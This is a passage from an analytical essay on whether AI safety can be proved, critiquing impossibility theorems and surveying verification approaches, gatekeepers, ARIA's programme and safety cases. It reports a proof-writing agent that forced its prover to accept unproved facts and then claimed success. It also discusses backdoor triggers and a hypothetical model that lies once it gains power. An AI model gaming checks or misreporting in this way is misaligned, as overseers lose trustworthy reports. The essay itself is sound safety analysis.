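Gödel's theorem extends this to systems that no proof in a fixed formal system can cover. Pérez-Acle states that the theorems about gatekeepers do not imply that deployed agents fail or give a probability of harm. The theorems also do not show that rules for AI must be vague or endless. The rule "Never open breaker 12" has a short, exact definition, but no procedure confirms every program that obeys it.

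Failing to find a proof of safety is some evidence that an agent is unsafe, and the evidence is stronger when the tools can prove safety for more of the agents that are safe. Suppose half of all candidate agents are safe, and the tools can prove safety for one safe agent in five. An agent without a proof then has a 44 per cent chance of being safe, down from 50 per cent before the search. If the tools succeeded for 99 safe agents in 100, the chance would fall to 1 per cent. Current tools rarely succeed for large trained networks, so the lack of a proof is only weak evidence that such a network is dangerous.

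Several writers nevertheless make the stronger claim that safe advanced AI is itself impossible. They define safety in different ways, and their arguments depend heavily on the definition.

### The claim that safe systems have no volume

*The Alignment Trap* describes safe AI through machine learning as logically impossible. It starts from the premise that developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules a task requires. To train a safe system, they would need examples that cover every safety rule, which requires the list of rules they lack.

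But a rule can cover situations that nobody has listed. "No line may carry more than 500 megawatts" applies to infinitely many states of the grid, and engineers can write it down without giving examples. They can set this limit by hand even if the agent learns from data how to forecast demand. The paper's argument is stronger for rules such as "avoid harm", which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

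The paper then offers mathematical arguments. It calls a policy (a rule that maps each input to an output) perfectly safe if it does no harm on any input, and defines a policy's alignment error as the share of inputs on which it does harm. A policy is robustly safe if it causes no catastrophe on any input, or on any other input within a set distance of it. A ReLU network with n weights can be pictured as a point in n-dimensional space. The central theorem states that the robustly safe networks have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in this space, just as a line takes up no area on a page.

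The proof starts from a safe network and shows that some small change to its weights reduces its safety margin. It concludes that there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one, and therefore that the safe networks have no volume in weight space. Both steps fail. If the margin is well above the required minimum, a small enough change leaves the network safe. And even if every safe network had unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it, the safe networks could still fill almost all of weight space. Similarly, there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, yet a number chosen at random from that range is almost certainly not a fraction.

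A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose a network with one neuron takes demand x, scaled between 0 and 1, as its input and opens breaker 12 if ReLU(wx + b) exceeds 1. If w and b are both between 0 and 0.4, the neuron's output is at most 0.8, so the breaker stays closed. It would stay closed even if demand rose to 1.5. These safe values of (w, b) form a square of area 0.16.

The paper's own simulation is also hard to reconcile with its claim that, for any permitted error above zero, the set of policies that meet the limit has zero volume. If that were true, random sampling would almost certainly have found no such policies. But among 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372 per cent (about 186) had a hazard probability below 1 per cent. The paper presents this as evidence that safe policies are extremely rare, and under its sampling method they are.

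The proof of that extension to small errors reverses an inclusion. It treats every network with an error of at most 1 per cent as if it also had an error below some smaller limit, when only the converse is true. The extension also conflicts with the theorem's own assumption that the error changes continuously with the weights. Under that assumption, if a single perfectly safe network exists and developers can adjust its weights freely, all networks close enough to it have an error below 1 per cent, and together they have a positive volume.

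### Reaching a set of measure zero

Some safe sets do have measure zero. Suppose the agent cannot open breaker 12 if one weight is exactly 0. A random choice of weights will almost never produce an exact 0, but an engineer can set the weight to 0 or remove the connection. Rarity under random sampling therefore does not limit what people can build.

*The Alignment Trap* replies that training is a path through the space of networks, and that a typical path misses any set that is thin enough. But one assumption of this theorem is that almost every training path that starts outside the safe set stays outside it, which is nearly the whole conclusion. Training also doesn't follow a typical path, because it moves towards low values of whatever it minimises. Suppose a network with two weights, u and v, is safe only at u = v = 0, and training minimises u² + v². With a step size of ½, gradient descent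 changes u to u − ½ × 2u, which is 0, and does the same for v, so it reaches the safe point in one step from any starting point.

The paper also counts the functions that assign one of two actions to each situation. With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 2<sup>n</sup> situations and 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup> such functions. If n is 4 and only one function is safe, the safe share is one in 65,536. The share depends heavily on that assumption. If the only harmful choice is opening the breaker in one of the 16 situations, half of all the functions are safe.

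How rare dangerous systems are also depends on how one samples systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses the same type of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that difficult and harmful goals require coordinated actions over time, and that only a small fraction of randomly initialised predictors would produce outputs that keep such a plan viable. The paper acknowledges that this is not enough, because training changes the probabilities, so it also considers whether training could favour dangerous predictors by accident. Anyone who argues from rarity has to address the same question about the process that actually produces the system.

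### Allowing small errors

Another main result of *The Alignment Trap* is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly, and the coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP. Here, that evidence is one input on which the policy does harm.

The proof turns a logical formula with m variables into a policy with m input bits that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2<sup>m</sup> inputs, and deciding whether this holds is coNP-complete. The argument is correct and resembles the proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Both results concern the hardest cases in a large family, not every network.

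Engineers rarely demand perfection, so it matters whether the difficulty remains when they permit some errors. The paper argues that society will require an error of at most one in a billion, or 10<sup>−9</sup>, and that this falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof works only for tolerances below 2<sup>−m</sup>, where a single bad input is enough to exceed the limit. This threshold falls as m grows, so more complex systems leave the region covered by the proof:

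- With 30 or more input bits, 2<sup>−m</sup> is below 10<sup>−9</sup> and the proof does not apply to this tolerance.
- With 29 or fewer, the proof applies, but there are at most 537 million inputs. A computer that checks a billion a second could try them all in about half a second.

Deciding exactly whether the share of bad inputs is above or below 10<sup>−9</sup> may still be hard for large m, because it can require counting those inputs. Telling a perfectly safe policy from one that exceeds the limit is much easier. About three billion random tests without a failure would rule out an error rate above 10<sup>−9</sup> with 95 per cent confidence, however many input bits there are. As with all testing, the result covers only the distribution the tests are drawn from.

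Yao also describes a policy with a hidden cryptographic trigger and argues that verifying the policy's safety would require breaking the cryptography. However, the trigger in this construction causes a catastrophe on about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would all miss it only about one time in a million. A trigger that responded to very few inputs would be a serious problem for testing, but the proof does not use one.

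The paper ends with three options: limiting capability, accepting a risk that nobody can verify, or developing systems that are "safe by construction". The last would be pointless if safe advanced AI were impossible, so it is consistent only with the weaker claim that some current methods cannot provide a proof.

### Universal approximators

A few months later, Yao (2025) gave a different argument in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*. A universal approximator is a type of model, such as a neural network, that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if it is large enough. Yao argues that every useful universal approximator must contain dense "catastrophic" points.

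"Catastrophe" here means extreme sensitivity, where a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output. Such sensitivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. A protective relay that disconnects a line at 500 megawatts is extremely sensitive at that value, which is how it protects the line. A controller that keeps every breaker open regardless of the readings has no sensitivity, but it leaves the country without power.

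The central step extends a claim about functions in general to trained networks. Citing work by Hassler Whitney, Yao claims that almost every smooth function is dense with singularities. Yao also claims that universal approximators can represent such functions, and uses adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause a model to make gross errors, to argue that real tasks require them.

The fact that a type of network can represent a function does not mean that every network of that type computes it. A type that can approximate every continuous function also includes networks that compute "always keep breaker 12 closed". The appeal to Whitney also fails, because his theorem about smooth maps from one plane to another shows that the singularities of a typical map form curves with isolated special points on them, so they are not dense. Adversarial examples are a real weakness of particular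 trained networks, but they don't show that every solution to a task must have that weakness.

Yao also calculates a maximum safe complexity, which is about 2.8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> for two inputs, a perturbation of 0.001 and a 1 per cent limit on catastrophic points. Complexity is the number of neurons or parameters, so this maximum rules out even a one-parameter network that always outputs zero. Yao takes this as proof that no network can be safe, but it is better evidence of a mistake in the formula.

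The formula implies that catastrophic points become more common as the perturbation gets smaller. But a smaller perturbation crosses fewer of the boundaries where a ReLU network bends. Take a network with one layer of 100 neurons and inputs from a disc of radius 1. Each neuron's bend is a straight line, and a perturbation of size 0.0001 can cross it only from points within 0.0001 of the line. Those points cover an area of at most 0.0004, so the points near all 100 lines cover at most 1.3 per cent of the disc. The formula puts practically 100 per cent of the disc in the catastrophic region.

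A much weaker version of the claim is true. If a classifier's inputs vary continuously and it labels some "safe" and others "dangerous", there must be a boundary where a tiny change flips the label. Engineers can make this harmless by placing the boundary well inside the safe range, for example by rejecting loads above 450 megawatts on a line that fails at 500. Yao concedes that networks are useful in practice, partly because random inputs rarely trigger the predicted failures, but argues that some "residual uncontrollability" always remains.

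### Safety as never making a false claim

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. The proof is valid, but the three words have special meanings:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

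In the simplest version, a system A always gives an answer when asked whether a program halts. The proof uses a program G that runs A on the question of whether G itself halts. If A outputs that G halts, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops at once.

1. If A answered that G halts, the claim would be false.
2. A safe system therefore never gives this answer.
3. It follows that G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe has now proved that G halts, but A itself cannot report this.

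A human can solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI under the definition. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to searching networks of connected points. They also weaken the definition of safety so that the system may state probabilities that are within 0.25 of the truth. Under this weaker definition, some program halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

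People fail the same test. Suppose a lamp lights up if and only if Alice predicts that it will stay dark. If Alice never makes a false claim, she can't predict this, so the lamp stays dark. Everyone else can work this out and say so, but Alice can't. Few people would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. The human advantage over A also depends on an extra assumption. Both can prove "if A is safe, G halts", but the human concludes that G halts by assuming that A is safe, which A is not given. A system that tried to add this assumption about itself would run into the same difficulty as the agent that tries to trust its successor's proofs.

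The result also has little to do with harm. A system that answers "don't know" to every question is safe in this sense, and so is one that opens every breaker in the country without making any claim. The theorem implies that someone could write a control script that halts only if the grid agent does not declare that the script halts. The agent would have to abstain on that question, but the grid does not need such a script. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their systems could still solve a vast number of interesting problems and that looser definitions of safety and trust may be enough in practice. They add that self-referential questions may become less far-fetched as systems become more general.

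### Goals that fit every test

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a Scientific American opinion article, Arvan (2025) argues that nobody can reliably establish that a language model shares human values. A model is safe in the relevant sense only if it will behave well in every situation it may face, including those in which it has power over people.

The central step compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and to lie after that. Both fit the same data up to that date. Since infinitely many rules fit the same data in this way, Arvan concludes that tests can provide only an illusion of safety, and that studying a model's internal workings does not help.

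This is a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green when observed before a certain time and blue otherwise, so every emerald observed so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that most jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) exploit a condition like the time in the definition of "grue". A model trained on safe responses may have learned to be safe only when that condition is absent.

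The puzzle shows that test data alone cannot identify the rule, much as Santos-Grueiro's theorem does. It does not show that all the rules that fit the data are equally likely. Arvan notes that infinitely many aligned and misaligned goals fit the same data, but counting two infinite sets does not give a probability for either. A common way to assign probabilities is to give each rule a weight that halves with every extra bit in its description. Suppose "and then start lying" adds 20 bits to the rule "tell the truth", plus however many bits the starting date needs. The weights of all possible dates add up to at most 1, so the infinitely many rules of this form together have at most 2<sup>−20</sup>, about one millionth, of the honest rule's weight.

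Training may not favour short rules in this way, and it could even reward a model for recognising tests. So although the calculation shows that infinitely many alternatives can have a tiny total probability, it does not show that language models are honest. Without some preference among rules, Arvan's argument would also apply to bridges, since every observation so far fits the theory that steel will lose its strength tomorrow.

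The argument also treats a network as if inspectors could know it only by its past behaviour. But a network's weights determine its output for every input, including ones it has never received, so two networks with the same weights cannot differ in what they would do after a certain date. If inspectors have the weights, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to work out the outputs. For a small enough network, a verifier can do this for a whole range of inputs at once. Arvan's argument is stronger for frontier models, which no tool can yet analyse this way, and for models whose weights will change.

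Arvan concludes that people can make AI behave "adequately" only in the way they make each other behave, through policing, the military and social incentives. That remedy relies on the same kind of inference as testing, because it assumes that deterrents that worked in the past will keep working.

### Control, safety and certainty

Yampolskiy argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI, and concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Safety here means 100 per cent certainty. The argument distinguishes four kinds of control, using a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

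- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and stops at a gym because it judges that the passenger needs exercise.

Yampolskiy argues that explicit control fails because no system can obey the order "Disobey!" Delegated control leaves the decisions to the AI, whose values may differ from ours. The two kinds in between trade some control for some safety and guarantee neither. Yampolskiy concludes that no kind of control guarantees both safety and human control.

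Operators can simply avoid giving this order, as with the similar one in Haider's argument. The conflict between control and safety is more serious. An operator might order the agent to disconnect a line when this would start a cascade, and the agent could not then both obey and prevent the blackout. Designers can settle such conflicts in advance by having the agent refuse any order that would overload a line. This gives operators slightly less control, but they may well prefer it.

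Lack of control is also different from danger. Yampolskiy accepts that losing control to an AI is not necessarily an existential risk, since it means only that people are no longer in charge. People may object strongly to that even if the AI never harms anyone, but that objection is separate from the concern about danger.

Yampolskiy also cites impossibility results from other fields as evidence. One, from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, is that a regulator that responds to errors can never be 100 per cent effective, because if it eliminated all error it would have nothing to respond to. Power grids rely on such regulators. Many generators respond to deviations from the standard frequency of 50 or 60 hertz, so they cannot hold it there exactly. But the equipment tolerates small deviations, so the grid still works. A proof that perfect control is impossible therefore rules out safety only if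 safety requires perfect control.

Yampolskiy also quotes an argument about the whole world instead of one system. Even if developers built an AI with a proof of safety, someone could copy it, remove the safeguards and distribute the result, or build a dangerous system independently. This is a serious problem. The proof would not cover the modified copy, but it would still be correct about the original system.

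Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, objected more generally that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. None of the arguments above covers every design. Yampolskiy, for one, allows that people could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only limited risk.

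## Guarantees that can be given, and what they assume

A government that gives up on a universal guarantee can still ask for a narrower one. The grid's operators need a checker that approves the control scripts the grid depends on and never approves a dangerous one. The checker doesn't have to determine, for every script the agent could write, whether it is safe.

### The admission theorem

Pérez-Acle proves when such a checker exists. Let P be the set of all permitted programs, such as those that never open breaker 12. Let O be the programs in P that the checker must admit. The checker succeeds if the set A of programs that it admits satisfies

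O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A must include every program in O and no forbidden program. The checker may admit or reject any other permitted program. By the admission theorem, a checker that always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some decidable set A meets this condition. This is because an algorithm that decides A can serve as the checker, and a checker that always reaches a verdict decides the set it admits. If the checker may run forever on some programs without reaching a verdict, a confirmable A is enough.

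If the operators insist on admitting every safe script, O equals P, so A must also equal P. No such checker exists for "never open breaker 12", because the set of programs that obey this rule isn't even confirmable. But building a checker can be easy if the operators need only scripts of a recognisable form. Pérez-Acle's example is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. On the grid, O might consist of scripts that only set each power station's output to a fixed number, which a checker can recognise from their text.

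The simplest checkable rules may exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "admit only models that contain no forbidden action anywhere" on every deterministic model with three, four or five states. The rule never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9 per cent at three states to 47.3 per cent at five. A model that contains the forbidden action can still be safe, because it may never reach the state where the action occurs.

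### Checkers already in use

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, through a mechanism called eBPF. A verifier examines each program first and admits only those it can prove safe. This design gives up completeness, meaning that the verifier rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite in a form it accepts.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula helped to develop in the 1990s, requires the supplier of a program to attach a proof of its safety. The recipient only has to check the proof, so the checker can be small. The scheme can also accept complicated programs that an automatic verifier could not analyse. But the supplier has to find the proof, and Pérez-Acle's results imply that any such scheme still excludes infinitely many safe programs.

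Ethereum, a network on which users run shared programs, limits the computation in each transaction with a budget called gas. When a program is limited to T steps, running it shows what it will do within that limit. The result doesn't cover later steps, and in the worst case a check that is always correct takes about as long as the program itself. A grid script with a budget of one minute could first run for a minute on a simulated grid, but by then its measurements would be a minute old.

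A runtime monitor lets every program run but blocks a forbidden operation when a program attempts it. For example, a device on a power grid could block any command to open breaker 12. The blocked program then no longer runs as written. If a script closes one breaker and then tries to open breaker 12, blocking the second command could leave the grid in a state that nobody planned.

These mechanisms control what a program does. To guarantee that its commands won't cause a blackout, engineers also need a model of the grid.

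### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024 as a name for approaches that include such a model. Under their definition, an AI system must come with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a specification, a world model and a verifier that meet three conditions:

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.
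- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.
- The world model covers all future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it should overestimate the range of what could happen.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, an upper limit on the probability that it does, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate as computing time increases. The definition allows any kind of AI system, including one that nobody can interpret, because the verifier can check the system's outputs instead of its internal workings.

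Each component can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | A full account of what humans might want in every context |
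| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Tests with a known limit on how much they have left unchecked | A proof short enough for people to read |

For a strong guarantee, they require at least the intermediate level of verifier shown here.

People are hard to include in a world model because their behaviour is difficult to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A model of the grid could allow any pattern of car charging that stays below 8 gigawatts in total. The proof would then hold no matter when people charged their cars, as long as the total stayed below that limit.

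Some critics think the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good models must be possible. This last argument is weaker because such an AI only has to predict the results of one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might follow. Inspectors might also be unable to read the AI's model.

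### Proofs that rest on physical law

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made an earlier, more ambitious proposal. Developers would use neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms but not to run powerful systems. Other AI tools would turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets its specification. It would run on "provably compliant hardware", which would execute only code that has a valid proof. The paper also proposes that the law require such proofs.

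Similar hardware would control physical devices through "provable contracts". A drone or a DNA synthesiser would check that an action met a formal specification before carrying it out. A second layer of contracts would control how people could change the first, for example by requiring a vote. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explained that "provable" here means the harm is impossible under the laws of physics, which no AI can break however intelligent it is.

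Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety is probably the only path to controllable AGI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

This inference holds only if the axioms describe the system completely. If they leave out which line breaker 7 connects, there may be no proof of safety, because some grid that fits the axioms has breaker 7 on the wrong line. But if the real breaker is on the right line, an attacker who cannot rewire it has nothing to exploit. Even for a fully described finite computer without outside input, where a list of all its states would prove any true safety property, the list may be far too long to produce. Failing to find a proof therefore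 does not show that the system has a flaw. A better reason to distrust unverified systems is that people keep finding security flaws in widely used software, as Tegmark and Omohundro also point out.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories appear completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. This is a good answer for a power grid, which a revision of quantum gravity would not affect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the more practical difficulty that even perfect laws of physics do not supply the initial conditions. To predict whether a power line will overheat, engineers also need to know its present temperature and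 the condition of the cable.

Hardware can fail physically too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware they run on. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that a device will detect tampering and erase its secret keys, but they accept that someone with enough energy could probably destroy any device. They also warn that attackers could trigger the erasure deliberately to disable a device. On the grid, this might leave operators unable to control a substation.

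### Whether the difficulty has only moved

The writers in this dispute often mean different things by "guarantee". Tegmark and Omohundro say that anyone who wants an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should run only versions that provably obey those rules. Taken literally, this is close to a universal guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues define a conditional guarantee, which holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote that paper, has since said that the approach does not promise 100 per cent safety. She considers it suitable for well-understood domains such as power grids, but not for chatbots.

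In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, first objects that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large model. Even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools, and a proof that ignores rounding in its arithmetic may not apply to the real system. Ammann largely agrees about the weights. She and Omohundro propose putting a gatekeeper between the model and the world. The model would submit each action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper would check the proof. This answers the objection about weights, but the proof now has to connect the action to its effects.

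Hatfield-Dodds argues that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Andrew Dickson, another critic, cites the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used formal tools to rule out design errors in part of its landing system, but the proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson expects at best guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. Those would be conditional, so he mainly objects to the stronger claims of 2023.

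Ammann replies that a world model can be correct without being exact. A model might specify only that a cable stays below 50°C. A proof that holds for every temperature below 50°C doesn't require predicting the exact one. A monitor can compare measurements with the model and switch to a simpler controller if they don't match.

No proof can show that the cable will stay below 50°C, so the critics are right that the difficulty has moved to the assumption. This can still help, because measuring a cable's temperature is much easier than testing directly whether an agent will ever cause a blackout. The monitor checks an assumption on which the guarantee depends, so it is useful here in a way it would not be if the guarantee held under all conditions.

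### The example of DNA synthesis

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine machines that would refuse to make DNA without a proof that it is safe. Hatfield-Dodds replies that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson notes that an advanced simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Omohundro answers that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else, so the machine would not have to work out which sequences are safe. In Pérez-Acle's terms, the list is a decidable set A. This guarantee is feasible but narrower than "safe for humans", because it depends on the board's judgement about every sequence on the list.

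Ammann suggests a different check, which would model whether any protein a virus carries could help it enter a human cell, and would pass the virus if none could. Ammann accepts that this would also reject some useful gene therapies. The check could be sound for infection by that route and still miss a sequence that is dangerous for another reason, such as coding for a toxin. Both replies replace a claim about all harm with a claim about one exact property.

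### Short proofs and a backup controller

Critics also doubt that a proof about a complicated agent could cover the distant future. Ammann describes a design that needs only short-term proofs about the agent, because a simple backup controller can take over. Let R be the set of grid states from which the backup controller provably prevents a cascade.

1. The grid starts in R.
2. Before each command takes effect, a checker uses the world model to determine whether every possible next state is in R.
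3. If so, the command goes ahead and the grid remains in R.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over. The grid is still in R, so the backup controller can prevent a cascade.

This protection lasts as long as the world model is right about each step, even if nobody understands the agent's long-term plans. The long-term proof only has to cover the backup controller, which can be much simpler than the agent. The design also makes the specification easier to write, since the agent only has to keep the grid recoverable.

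The main drawback is reduced performance. On a heavily loaded grid, R may be so small that the backup controller runs the grid most of the time. The guarantee also fails if the world model leaves out something important, such as a breaker on the wrong line.

Dickson also asks how the buyer of a machine can know that it is the one the proof describes. A supplier could have changed the wiring or added a hidden entry point. Ammann replies that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that people must also be able to trust the hardware. The grid's inspectors would therefore need to examine the installed equipment as well as the proof.

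### ARIA's change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, began a programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop these ideas. ARIA originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

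In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, said that the latest general models had repeatedly exceeded expectations, so many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund would probably arrive without its help. The programme would instead build a broader set of tools for verifying software, hardware and multi-agent systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

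In May 2026 Ammann, by then the programme's director, added a second reason in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. An international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Ammann also reported that £18 million had moved from training models to building tools. Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and there is evidence that the approach works. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Later targets include energy, transport and medical devices.

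The new aims are more modest because a verified firewall protects only one thing that an AI might attack, whereas a gatekeeper was meant to limit what a powerful AI could do. The firewall's proof would guarantee nothing about an agent that already has permission to operate the grid.

Ammann still hopes to verify neural networks that control physical systems, using certificates that a computer learns. One kind is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system. Suppose the system is a power grid, the number is zero when the grid runs at its normal frequency and positive otherwise, and the controller makes the number fall at every step. Then the grid can never reach a state with a higher number than its starting state, so it stays safe if every dangerous state has a higher number. An AI can search for such a function, and a separate checker can confirm that it has these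 properties in a model of the grid.

### Proofs written by AI

Dickson expected AI to help write proofs, but doubted that it would help enough with world models, specifications and data about the world before it was too late. Progress on proofs has been rapid. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at proving that existing code met its specification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When the AI had to write both the code and the proof, it succeeded in 27 per cent of cases in Lean, 44 per cent in Rust and 82 per cent in Dafny, a language designed for verification.

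Much larger projects followed in 2026. In May, *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) described a program that imitates a RISC-V processor. An AI agent wrote the program's core, proved it correct and built it into working software without human intervention. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that an agent had proved all 217 lemmas in a set of safety proofs for the standard libraries of the Rust programming language.

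*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole software projects in August. The benchmark has 43 projects with 2,705 specifications, and an agent solves a project only if it proves every one. When agents had to write both the code and the proofs, the best one solved 27 projects. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, even when given working code to start from. The agents often tried to prove each specification separately when they needed a shared library of lemmas. They sometimes made a proof easier by writing simpler code that met the same specification.

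Verified software also now takes much less human effort to produce. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used AI agents to write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. An automatic prover checked 49,280 proof obligations, almost all for code that agents had written. For one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, the work took about six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer. Philipp estimates that the method reduced human effort by a factor of 20 to 40, but cautions that this comes from a single comparison.

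### Faults that the proofs did not catch

Philipp's project also shows what a successful proof can miss. One of its programs implements SSH, a standard for secure connections between computers. SSH derives each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order. The agent swapped the second and third values, but the prover still accepted every proof obligation. The two computers also appeared to connect correctly, because that stage did not use the new keys. The fault appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independently written program.

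The proof was correct, but it showed only that the program would not crash or misuse memory. Nobody had written the order of the four values into the specification. If Philipp had tested the program only against another copy of itself, both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and the connection would have worked.

The agent's FrodoKEM code had a similar fault. It packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The code met every proof obligation and passed the official tests for the smallest version, but the official tests for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

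Philipp lists several other things that the proofs take for granted:

- The specification matches the published standard.
- The running time does not reveal secrets in some way that the tests missed.
- The code outside the proof, such as the source of random numbers, works as described.
- The compiler, which has no proof of its own, translates the program correctly.

The agent also added assumptions of its own. When it could not complete some early proofs, it inserted commands that made the prover accept the missing facts, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the practice. The agent then marked many parts of the code as exempt from proof. Philipp could not ban all exemptions because some code legitimately needs them.

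Software can catch some of these problems. Ye and colleagues reject any proof that relies on an unapproved axiom. They also let agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the supplied code violates it. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But a specification can be consistent and still require the wrong behavior. If someone had written the swapped order into the SSH specification, the agent could have met it, and checking for contradictions would not have revealed the mistake.

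As proofs take less time, the specification therefore becomes a larger share of the work. Suppose a grid controller needs 100 days for proofs and ten days for a review of its specification and assumptions. If the proofs can be done 40 times faster, they take two and a half days, and the review accounts for 80 per cent of the total. Ammann expects the same shift, and the programme is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and surprising cases.

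For SSH, a published standard and an independent program were available to expose the error. The grid agent's world model has no such standard. Engineers could compare it with other teams' simulators and with records of past faults, but neither check would reveal a mistake that all the teams share about conditions the grid has never experienced.

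## Why certification is only one part of a safety argument

Even with a proof that a command is safe in a model of the grid, engineers must still show that the model matches the real grid. A safety case combines the proof with evidence of that match. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. A safety case consists of the scope (which system, used where), the objectives (how much risk is acceptable), the arguments and the evidence.

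*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could write safety cases, which six British industries already used. To give this kind of conditional guarantee, a developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below a threshold, for example 0.1 per cent.

### A safety case for the grid agent

The government might ask the agent's developers to support this claim:

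*For the next year, on the national grid as it now stands, the probability that the agent causes a cascading blackout is below 0.1 per cent.*

Even this limit may be too generous, since the same risk every year would add up to almost 10 per cent over a century. Clymer and colleagues divide the work into six steps, which developers could apply to the grid like this:

1. Define the system and the decision. The system includes the agent, the checker that examines its commands, the backup controller and the control-room staff.
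2. List the unacceptable outcomes. "No cascading blackout" becomes several narrower claims, such as "the agent never overloads a line" and "nobody outside the control room can give it orders".
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that the sensor readings are genuine.
4. Divide the system into parts that are small enough to analyse.
5. Estimate the risk that each part causes a blackout by itself.
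6. Estimate the risk from parts acting together. The backup controller and an operator might respond to the same fault by moving power onto the same spare line, and overload it.

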